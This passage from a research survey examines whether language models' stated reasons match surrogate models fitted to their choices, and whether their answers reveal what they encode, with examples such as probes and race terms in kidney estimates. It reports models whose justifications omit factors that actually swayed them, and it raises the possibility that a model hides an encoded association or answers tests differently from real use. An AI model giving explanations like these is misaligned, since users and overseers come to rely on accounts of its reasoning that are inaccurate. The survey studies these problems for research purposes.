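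A language model's explanation can completely omit something that influenced its answer. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested models on choosing the better of two responses, which carried irrelevant labels such as a date of 2025 or 1950. Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts on factual questions by 30%, in favour of the newer date. The models' written justifications never mentioned the labels, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

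Self-reports can also include factors that hardly matter. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) compares the reasons models gave for choosing hotels with the measured effect of each feature. The two rankings broadly agreed, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.85. However, a hotel's position in the list accounted for 4.1% of the total effect but appeared in at most 0.7% of the stated reasons. The hotel's brand accounted for 2.0%, yet one model mentioned it in 55% of its reasons.

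*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness by this kind of comparison. The researcher inserts a factor into the prompt and records whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the factor. The explanation is faithful if it mentions a factor that changed the decision, or omits one that didn't. This yes/no measure doesn't show how much weight the factor had, and neither does asking whether the model recognises the factor. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tested 13 models and found that those that identified the same piece of evidence when asked could still rely on it to very different degrees. When the researchers manipulated the evidence, some models' final choices hardly changed and others' almost completely reversed.

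### Comparing choices with stated reasons

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked language models to choose between two options and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In one set of problems, the options were public policies that differed in effectiveness, compliance, safety and ease of implementation. The other two sets were about drugs and software. Neither option was ever better on every attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

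The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to fit the surrogates and another 100 to test them. They wrote each problem in four versions, changing the order of the attributes and swapping the two options, and submitted each version three times. For each set of problems and each model setting, this gave 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing.

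To fit the surrogate, they coded low, medium and high as −1, 0 and 1. For each attribute $f$, they subtracted option B's level from option A's to get a difference $d_f$ between −2 and 2. If $p$ is the probability that the model chooses A, the surrogate is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

The intercept $\beta_0$ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. The contribution of attribute $f$ to a particular choice is

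$$C_f=\beta_f d_f$$

A positive contribution favours A and a negative one favours B. Freedman and Toni use "driver" for the attribute that most strongly supports the predicted option.

The table shows a worked example with an invented choice between two policies. The weights are the relative sizes of the coefficients that Freedman and Toni report for Qwen3-14B without extended reasoning.

| Attribute | Relative weight | Policy A | Policy B | Difference | Contribution |
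|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.399 | high | medium | +1 | +0.399 |
| Compliance | 0.223 | medium | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 0.216 | high | medium | +1 | +0.216 |
| Ease of implementation | 0.162 | low | high | −2 | −0.324 |
| Total | | | | | +0.291 |

Without the intercept, the total is positive, so the surrogate predicts A. The driver is effectiveness. Ease of implementation has the smallest weight but contributes more than safety because the policies differ by two levels on it. It can't be the driver, since it favours B. Relative weights are enough to find the predicted option and the driver, but not the probability. If the actual coefficients added up to 5, the log-odds would be 1.46 and the probability of choosing A would be 81%.

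Across the test problems, the surrogates predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. Equal weights, which did well in Dawes's comparison, predicted only 69.2%. The sizes of the weights matter more here because a surrogate has to reproduce the model's priorities, whereas Dawes was predicting real outcomes.

The attribute the model named matched the surrogate's driver in only 61.0% of answers. The rate ranged from 36.8% (GPT-5-nano on software, without extended reasoning) to 85.2% (GPT-5-mini on policies, with extended reasoning). Extended reasoning raised the rate for three of the four models in every set of problems. It lowered the rate for Ministral, whose choices also became harder to predict. When Freedman and Toni used a separate prompt to ask the models to score how decisive each attribute was, the top-scoring attribute matched the driver about as often overall (61.3%).

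The 61.0% figure makes the self-reports look worse than they were. When the surrogate predicts the wrong option, its driver favours the option that the model rejected, so a model that names a reason for its own choice can't match it. Among the choices that the surrogate predicted correctly, agreement could have been as high as 76% (61.0 divided by 80.4). But naming a random attribute that favours the chosen option would also often match the driver, because there are often only one or two such attributes. It would match about 59% of the time if all combinations of levels were equally likely and the option with more attributes in its favour won.

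The models did not name attributes arbitrarily, though. In two variants of the drug problems, Freedman and Toni replaced one attribute with an irrelevant one, either the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, and the models named it in at most 0.3% of answers.

A self-report can be right even when it doesn't match the surrogate. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a study of how people judge AI responses, gives three possible reasons why people's stated weights differ from fitted ones: they may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or have different attributes in mind from those the researcher measured. Freedman and Toni largely avoided the third problem by making the model choose from the same four attributes that the surrogate used.

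Across different versions and repeats of the same problem, two answers agreed on the option only 73.3% of the time and on the attribute only 62.4% of the time. A formula that predicted one option for all twelve answers to a problem could therefore match at most about 86% of them, so the surrogates' 80.4% was close to the limit. The separate decisiveness scores were more consistent than the direct answers but didn't match the driver any better, so a consistent self-report isn't necessarily accurate.

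Near ties caused some of the disagreement too. In the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions to the chosen option were closest together, the named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time. In the quarter where they were furthest apart, the rate was 11.0%. The driver also depends slightly on the form of the surrogate. Freedman and Toni fitted two alternative surrogates, one with separate coefficients for one-level and two-level differences and one that looked up each combination of differences in the data. Any two of the three surrogates disagreed about the driver in 4% to 7% of cases.

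### Changing one attribute at a time

An intervention test can help decide between the surrogate's driver and the attribute that the language model named. Suppose the language model in the example chose policy A and named safety. If the researcher sets effectiveness to medium for both policies, the total falls to −0.108 and the surrogate predicts a switch to B. If the researcher instead sets safety to medium for both, the total is +0.075 and the surrogate still predicts A. The researcher can then give both changed problems to the language model and see which change alters its choice.

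Freedman and Toni ran this test on three combinations of model and topic: GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software, all without extended reasoning. In 314 cases, the named attribute differed from the attribute the surrogate identified as the main support for the model's actual choice. The table shows how often each change altered the choice in those cases.

| Change to the problem | Surrogate's attribute | Named attribute |
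|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because a surrogate can reproduce most of the language model's choices and still be wrong about which attribute decided a particular one. The intervention uses new answers from the model to test whether the attribute mattered, and the attribute the surrogate identified could have done worse than the one the model named.

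Setting an attribute to medium for both options is a cleaner test than removing it, because the model may infer what the prompt leaves out, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the heart disease experiment. The gap between the two columns was also wider when the attribute was set to medium, at 29 points compared with 23 when it was removed.

Some choices would have changed without any intervention because the answers vary. This should affect both columns about equally, so the gap between them is more informative than either rate alone. Changing the named attributes altered about a third of the choices, so they had some relevance too. The surrogate could still be right when changing its attribute had no effect. If policy A were also better on compliance, for example, it could still win after losing its advantage in effectiveness.

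The 314 cases come from only three of the 24 combinations of model setting and topic, and the problems are much simpler than most real decisions. Freedman and Toni found a similar pattern when two of the models chose between two cybersecurity plans for a hospital, each with six attributes. The surrogates predicted 84.7% and 89.0% of the choices, while the attribute the model named matched the driver in 64.4% and 56.0% of answers. The stated reasons were also less stable than the choices. Setting one attribute to medium for both plans changed the choice in 9% to 24% of cases, depending on the model and attribute, but changed the named attribute in 17% to 43%.

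The same test would work for a medical surrogate. GPT-4's formula for heart disease added 7.3 percentage points to the risk of the 64-year-old woman in the printed example because she had abnormal blood fats (dyslipidemia). A researcher could send GPT-4 her description again, changing "with dyslipidemia" to "without dyslipidemia". If the printed answer of 9.5% came from GPT-4, a fall of 7.3 points would leave her with a risk of 2.2%. A smaller fall would show that the average coefficient doesn't apply to her.

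### Using the stated reasons as inputs

Free text, such as a film review, has no ready-made list of attributes. In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) get the list from the model. Their method, the Local Attribution Mapping Probe, uses the reasons a model gives for one answer as the input variables of a local surrogate.

The researcher asks the model to classify a text and to report a probability, the factors behind the classification, and a weight for each factor. The researcher repeats the request several times and has the model combine the factors into a list of five. For a film review, the list might include "weak humour" with a weight of 0.6. The researcher then changes all the weights slightly at random, sends them back with the same text and factors, and asks for a new probability. After many repetitions, a linear regression of the probabilities on the weights gives the surrogate

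$$p=\beta_1w_1+\dots+\beta_5w_5+\text{error}$$

The size of the random changes matters. Over a wide range, the relation between weights and probability may curve too much for a straight line, while over a narrow range the effects are hard to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues estimate the surrogate's squared error as

$$\text{MSE}(\delta)=\frac{\lVert H\rVert^2\delta^4}{36}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\delta^d}$$

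where $\delta$ is the largest change allowed, $H$ measures the curvature, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $n$ is the number of repetitions and $d$ is the number of factors. The first term grows with $\delta$ and the second shrinks. The error is smallest at

$$\delta^{*}=\left(\frac{9d\sigma^2}{n\lVert H\rVert^2}\right)^{1/(4+d)}$$

The researcher discards any initial changes outside the best range, $\delta^{*}$, before fitting the surrogate. With five factors, the exponent is 1/9, so quadrupling the number of repetitions narrows that range by only about 14%.

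Chen and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, separating harmless prompts from controversial ones, and detecting hateful comments. The table shows the average R² of the surrogates.

| | Film reviews | Controversial prompts | Hateful comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
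| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Even the best result leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Chen and colleagues attribute the low values to the shape of the relation, since changing the weights hardly moves the model's probability when it is already near 0 or 1. Random variation in the reported probabilities may also contribute.

They also tested whether the surrogates could predict the target model's answers about new text. A language model rewrote each text to reflect changed weights, and the target model then reported a new probability and new weights. The surrogates' predictions from these new weights were closer to the new probabilities than a constant guess of 0.5 was. However, this result doesn't show that the stated factors determined the original classification. In the published example, the rewriting changed "thoroughly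 uninteresting" to "somewhat engaging", which makes the whole review more positive, so a model would probably raise its probability whatever factors it had relied on.

People also checked whether the direction of each coefficient made sense. Agreement was between 0.62 and 0.84 for film reviews. For gastroenterology case studies, the models' agreement with three specialists ranged from 0.461 for Mistral Large to 0.697 for GPT-4.1-mini, while the specialists' agreement with each other was 0.635. But a plausible reason that the model never used would also score well on this test.

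LAMP can produce an orderly surrogate even if none of the stated factors affected the original answer. Suppose a review ends with "2/10" and the model bases its classification on that score, but cites weak humour and a mean tone. When the researcher changes the weights on humour and tone, the model may adjust its probability to fit the new weights because they are now in the prompt. The regression will then give sensible coefficients for humour and tone, and none for the score. Chen and colleagues say they are testing whether the model's reasons and probabilities are consistent, not whether the reasons are causally correct. To test the reasons themselves, the researcher would have to change the review, for instance by deleting only the score.

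Cao and colleagues' formulas also use the model's own judgments as inputs, but the researchers chose the attributes themselves. When they refitted the formulas with the same attribute judgments for every model, the weights still differed about as much between models as before, with an average correlation of 0.575. The differences therefore didn't come only from how each model judged the attributes.

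### Models with known weights

When a surrogate and a self-report disagree about an ordinary language model, nobody can check which is right, because nobody knows the true weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to follow weights they had chosen, much as Liu and Yang planted known flaws in their stroke models.

The researchers invented 100 shoppers, each with a different kind of decision to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condominiums. Each decision had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, with random weights between −100 and 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each shopper without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per shopper and used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In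 separate prompts, they asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Regression weights with the intended weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Self-reported weights with the regression weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training in accurate reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Self-reports from the original models with the regression weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

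The regression weights correlated much more strongly with the intended weights than with the self-reports. But the correlations with the intended weights, 0.84 and 0.87, depend both on how well the models learned those weights and on how well the regression estimated what they had learned. Fifty choices per shopper also leave some error in the regression weights, which lowers their correlation with the self-reports.

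The self-reports still contained information. Because the weights were random, the models could not have used common sense to guess, for example, that Macbeth preferred low ceilings, and the original models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights. For the additional training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the shoppers and tested them on the other half. The training also raised the correlation for 100 new shoppers, for whom the models had no instilled weights, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

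People can do at least as well. Morris and colleagues asked participants to make 100 choices between homes or films with nine attributes and then report how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. The high figures for homes were partly due to people who considered only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without them, the averages fell to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Only 40% of participants used a full weighted sum, while the rest took shortcuts. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone used a weighted sum, which probably made people's self-reports look less accurate than they were. A surrogate with the wrong form could do the same to a language model's self-reports.

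Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the test on open models and found that a model can learn to choose correctly long before it can report its weights. They compared an early and a later training checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In the early checkpoint, the fitted weights correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but the self-reports correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted weights. In the later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to report its weights. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about equally well but never learned to report accurately, and the self-reports of two of them ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A regression on the choices would have worked for all of these models, but the value of asking a model for its weights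 depended on its size and how long it had been trained.

Even an accurate self-report may not come from the process that produced the choice. In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) note that training could teach a model to favour low ceilings and, separately, to describe itself as favouring them. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that Plunkett and colleagues ruled out guessing from the prompt, but say the models may have been repeating stored knowledge about themselves. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models did, even when the outside models were stronger. Morris and Plunkett warn that stored self-descriptions may fail in situations unlike the training examples, so a researcher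 who relies on self-reports would need to recheck them against the model's choices whenever the type of decision changes.

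## Whether the answers show what the model has encoded

A surrogate that passes these tests describes how a language model's answers depend on the inputs. Han and colleagues also conclude that the surrogate's coefficients quantify what the language model has encoded, meaning what the language model's parameters hold about a subject, whether or not its answers show it. They write that they "hypothesized and confirmed" this, but they did not compare the coefficients with an independent measure of what the models had encoded in any of their experiments. Their conclusion therefore depends on several assumptions, any of which could be false.

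### What the conclusion assumes

One assumption is that the model's answers to the prompt show what it has encoded. This would be false if a different prompt, more room for reasoning or a measurement of the model's internal states revealed an association missing from the original answers.

The conclusion also assumes that the coefficients would be similar if the prompt were worded differently. That assumption would be false if the race multiplier were 1.15 with some wordings and 1.00 with others.

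It also assumes that the answer reflects the model's own estimate rather than a role it has adopted or a rule of caution. After initial training on text, developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A model could learn at that stage to leave race out of medical answers while still encoding the association it learned from older textbooks.

The kidney experiment can't rule this out, because the prompt asked for the eGFR, which is by definition the output of an equation. A model might return the race-free figure that a laboratory would print, yet give a different figure if asked how much fluid the patient's kidneys filter. The race-free 2021 equation does underestimate filtration in Black patients on average. A researcher can test for this by asking about the same patients both ways, or by giving the model a role, such as a laboratory technician in 2015. If the multiplier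 changed, the original coefficient would partly reflect a reporting convention or a role.

Finally, the conclusion assumes that a model answers test questions the same way it answers users' questions. This assumption would be false if the model's answers changed when the same question looked more like ordinary use.

These assumptions matter more when a surrogate shows no effect than when it shows one. GPT-4 raised its kidney estimates for Black patients, although the prompt contained no equation and race was independent of the other inputs. The adjustment can only have come from what GPT-4 had learned, so a single prompt is enough to show that something in its parameters produces it. But an effect that doesn't appear with one prompt might still appear with another.

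### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

There is direct evidence that a model can hold information its answers don't show. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question $q$, let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including variants such as "NYC" and "New York City", and let $W$ be a set of plausible wrong answers. A scoring function $S$ gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge, according to that score, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

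$$K_q=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\big]$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages $K_q$ over all phrasings of the question, and it counts knowledge of the fact as perfect if the model ranks every pair correctly for every phrasing.

The result depends on the choice of $S$. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden state (the numbers the model computes while processing the question and answer) to estimate whether the answer is correct. They say a model has hidden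 knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

The table shows one of their examples, in which Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
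| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Someone who saw only Gemma's usual answer, "BMW", would conclude that it didn't know who made the bus.

The full study used about 1,700 questions about who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which label a musician records for and which company makes a product. These questions have one right answer, which is hard to guess. The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, whose parameters are public. For each question, the researchers took the model's default answer, sampled 1,000 more, and added the reference answer if it was missing, which happened for 64% of the questions. Another language model marked the answers,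 and its marks were more than 99% accurate when checked by hand.

The probe ranked answers better than any external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than the best external score's (for example, 0.70 rather than 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so models differ a lot in how much encoded information their outputs leave out.

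For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. This figure drops to 7.2% if the model must also have given the correct answer a probability below 1%. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the candidates raised it to 32.0%.

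The study concerns facts, where an answer such as "Volvo Buses" is either right or wrong. A race multiplier is a quantity that affects thousands of estimates, and there is no list of correct and wrong answers to rank. The results therefore show that answers can omit what a model holds, but not how often this happens with coefficients. The researchers also used only one wording per question, although their definition includes every wording, so another wording might have produced some of the answers that seemed hidden.

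### Whether the probe adds knowledge of its own

A probe is also a trained model, so some of the knowledge it appears to find in the language model could come from its own training. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on 2,000 other questions and removed overlaps with the test, so it can't have learned the tested facts. It could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like, for example that longer names are more often right. To keep it from merely learning which questions were easy, the researchers trained it on pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, using questions that the language model had answered correctly by default.

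*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, describes a common check called the control task. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on the same inputs with random labels, then subtracts its accuracy from that of the original probe. The difference is called selectivity. If accuracy is 90% with the real labels and 85% with the random ones, most of the original probe's success could come from its own capacity to learn. A selective probe can still mislead if two features tend to occur together. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe that seems to detect grammatical categories but may only be recognising individual words.

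*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states are more useful to a probe than another model's. The probes predicted from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Overall, probes that used a different model's hidden states did about as well. This was partly because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so signs that a question was hard for one usually applied to the other. On factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, using a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5%, but in mathematics it gave none. An eGFR estimate needs both remembered numbers and arithmetic, so it's unclear which result would apply to it.

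Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, where guessing gives 0.5. The log-odds of "yes" against "no" always favoured "yes", but they tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off on the log-odds raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the hidden states, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the log-odds.

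A badly placed cut-off can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because that study compared rankings, and adding the same amount to every score leaves a ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This is a more serious challenge to *Inside-Out*. Testing such features on the short names in *Inside-Out* would show how much of the probe's advantage came from the names themselves. Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic problems, though, and none of their models had more than 8 billion parameters.

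Even a sound probe shows only that information is available in the hidden state. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work in which probes accurately detected properties that a model didn't need for its task. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it from the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

### Facts that need the right context

Researchers can also look for unexpressed knowledge by changing the prompt, which works for closed models too. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and defined "encoded" and "known" by behaviour. They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question. They count it as known if the model can usually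 answer each of four questions about it without the passage. Two of the questions follow the source's direction ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

A fact therefore counts as encoded if the model succeeds once, but as known only if it succeeds on every question. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. When reasoning-trained models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't otherwise recall, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Models also did worse on reverse questions, but usually not when they could choose from a list. Calderon and colleagues suggest that knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may simply need the right context.

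Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons. This result is more favorable to surrogates than the earlier evidence on prompts, but the questions each had a single right answer. A risk estimate does not, so its level can shift without becoming obviously wrong.

The extra text a model produces while reasoning can help even if it has no content. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning helped more, partly because the model recalled related facts while reasoning. False facts in the reasoning, however, made a wrong final answer more likely. When a prompt allows only a number as the answer, as in the heart disease experiment, the model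 gets neither benefit. The resulting coefficients describe what the model can produce immediately, which may be less than it has encoded.

### Two readings of Gemini's race coefficient

In the kidney experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro's race multiplier was only 1.008. Either Gemini had no association between race and kidney function that could affect its estimates, or it had one that these answers didn't show.

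Laboratories used the 2009 equation for over a decade, so Gemini's training text almost certainly included it. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of models' knowledge rarely check what the models were trained on, and only Google could check this for Gemini. But even if Gemini can reproduce the equation, including its race term, it could still make estimates that race doesn't affect.

Gemini lowered its estimates of lung function for Black patients, so it was not following a general rule to ignore race, though it could have learned a narrower rule about kidneys. It also wasn't simply applying the race-free 2021 equation, because its other coefficients didn't match.

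An average multiplier of 1.008 could also come from a large adjustment that Gemini made only occasionally. On the regression's logarithmic scale, the old multiplier of 1.159 is 0.148 and Gemini's is 0.008. If Gemini applied the old multiplier to a share $s$ of Black patients and no adjustment to the rest, then $0.148\,s=0.008$, so $s$ is about 5%, or roughly 500 of the 10,000 Black patients in the experiment. To check, a researcher could send Gemini each patient's details twice, changing only the race, and see whether most pairs of answers differ slightly or a few differ by about 16%.

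The table lists further tests, none of which needs access to the model's parameters.

| Test | Expected if the association is absent | Expected if it is present but not expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the measured filtration rate instead of the eGFR | Multiplier stays near 1 | Multiplier rises |
| Set the case in a clinic in 2015, without naming an equation | Multiplier stays near 1 | Multiplier rises towards 1.16 |
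| Let the model reason before it answers | Multiplier stays near 1 | Multiplier rises, or the reasoning considers a race adjustment and rejects it |
| Offer two values, one 16% higher, and ask which is more likely | Same choices for Black and white patients | Higher value chosen more often for Black patients |
| Compare the token probabilities for different values | Same for Black and white patients | Higher values more probable for Black patients |

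A changed prompt can also create the effect it is meant to reveal. Mentioning race together with the date 2015 might lead a model to adjust its estimate as if the researcher had asked it to. To check for this, the researcher should run the same tests with a feature that no kidney equation has used, such as being left-handed. If left-handed patients' estimates also changed, the prompt itself would be the likely cause.

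The tests also can't prove absence, because they can't cover every prompt. If the multiplier stayed near 1 in every test, the practical risk would be low for prompts of these kinds, and the first reading would become more plausible.

With an open model, researchers could also train a probe on the hidden states to predict the eGFR of white patients, then apply it to Black patients who are otherwise identical. If the probe predicted higher values for the Black patients, but not for patients described as left-handed, the hidden states would contain an association between being Black and having a higher eGFR. Training a probe to detect race itself would be pointless, since the prompt states it.

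Villuri and colleagues suggest how to interpret such a result. If the output probabilities contain the information but the answers don't, the cut-off is badly placed, and a better prompt or a correction to the probabilities can make the answers reflect the information. If only the probe finds it, the model encodes the information but doesn't show it in its output. If neither the probabilities nor the probe reveal it, a probe of this kind can't recover anything. They tested this last case with a task in which Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant's moves across a grid. When there were too many moves for the model to follow, the probe did little better than chance (an AUC of 0.58), which shows that it doesn't detect knowledge in every case.

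### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Asking whether a model's answers show what it has encoded assumes that knowing or believing something means having it stored. Schwitzgebel rejects this assumption in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. He argues that believing something means being disposed to act, feel and think in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will tend to say so, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them, and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. An alien with the same dispositions would have the same belief, even if its internal structure were completely different. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert consists of having extraverted tendencies, even though the person's brain explains why they have them.

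He argues that this is also what people want to know when they ask about beliefs, because they care about what someone will do, feel and infer. A doctor who wonders whether GPT-4 associates race with kidney function mostly wants to know whether race will affect its estimates for patients. If this account is right, a coefficient directly measures part of the belief rather than serving as a proxy for something hidden.

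It is only a small part, though. The dispositions have to hold robustly across many situations, and the kidney experiment used one template. Conscious experience also matters on Schwitzgebel's account, so a system without it could be at best a borderline believer. For AI systems he proposes the term "belief\*", which leaves experience out. A language model has a belief\* in a claim if, among other things, it consistently states the claim when asked directly and often relies on it when it is relevant to something else. GPT-4 partly met both conditions for the race adjustment, since it sometimes recommended using race when asked about the method and also raised its estimates for Black patients.

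Freedman and Toni apply this view to their fitted formulas. They credit the language models with "superficial belief", meaning stable priorities within a narrow kind of decision, because the formulas predicted most new choices. They don't claim that language models have beliefs in general.

A disposition can exist without showing itself. Someone can believe a friend's new dungarees are hideous but keep quiet out of kindness. Similarly, if Gemini had learned a rule to leave race out of kidney estimates but would use it in other circumstances, the rule would be masking a disposition to use race. So a defender of this account has as much reason as anyone to try other prompts, but doesn't need to look at hidden states.

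Whether a model has encoded an association sometimes has no yes-or-no answer. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), Schwitzgebel discusses people who sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but often act as if they weren't. He argues that it isn't quite right to say either that they believe in equality or that they don't. GPT-4 applied a much smaller race adjustment to lung capacity than the one it had stated, and Gemini adjusted for race in lung function but hardly at all for kidneys. On this view, researchers should report how large the adjustment is, for which organ and with which prompts, instead of continuing to ask whether either model really holds the association.

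### Stricter standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), think that behaviour is poor evidence of what a language model believes. An economist can find out what people believe by offering them bets or by paying them more for accurate forecasts. Neither method works on language models, which can't receive payment and may have no preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein also noted that models did little except produce text, which was true in 2024. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so there is more behaviour to study, but it is still unclear what reward would give them an incentive to answer honestly.

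On the other hand, researchers can inspect and alter an open model's internal computation far more precisely than a person's brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for internal representations of truth, meaning some way in which the model marks a sentence as true or false and uses the mark in deciding what to output. They set four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

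- accuracy: the marks mostly match the facts in areas where the model should be well informed
- coherence: the marks fit together, so that a sentence and its negation don't both count as true
- uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects
- use: the marks affect what the model outputs

The probe in *Inside-Out* provides evidence of accuracy, but the researchers didn't test whether the models used the information the probe read. A regression on answers meets even less of the standard. It shows that the word "Black" changed GPT-4's output, but not that GPT-4 represents any claim about race and kidneys as true. The adjustment might come from a memorised formula unconnected to how GPT-4 judges statements about muscle mass or creatinine.

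Researchers therefore need to define "encoded" whenever they use it. Calderon and colleagues use a behavioural definition for facts, under which one success is enough. By that definition, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have encoded a race adjustment for kidneys, and nobody yet knows whether Gemini has. On Schwitzgebel's view, the word wrongly suggests a stored item, and the data support only the claim that GPT-4 tends to raise its estimates for Black patients. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, calling the adjustment a belief would require evidence from inside the models, which the models' developers would have to provide.

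## What behaviour leaves open about the mechanism

The answers show that the word "Black" raised GPT-4's estimates of kidney function, and by how much, but not how GPT-4 computed those estimates. GPT-4 might have applied the 2009 equation with its race term, or it might have learned a rough tendency to give higher values for Black patients. Either could produce a multiplier of about 1.15. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation. Further queries can rule out some explanations, but others will always fit the answers equally well.

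### Several routes to one kidney estimate

One of the replies that Han and colleagues print for a 58-year-old white woman with a creatinine of 0.8 is 85.35, which is also the 2021 CKD-EPI equation's result for her. The calculation, which is not in their paper, is

$$142\times\left(\tfrac{0.8}{0.7}\right)^{-1.200}\times 0.9938^{58}\times 1.012 = 85.35$$

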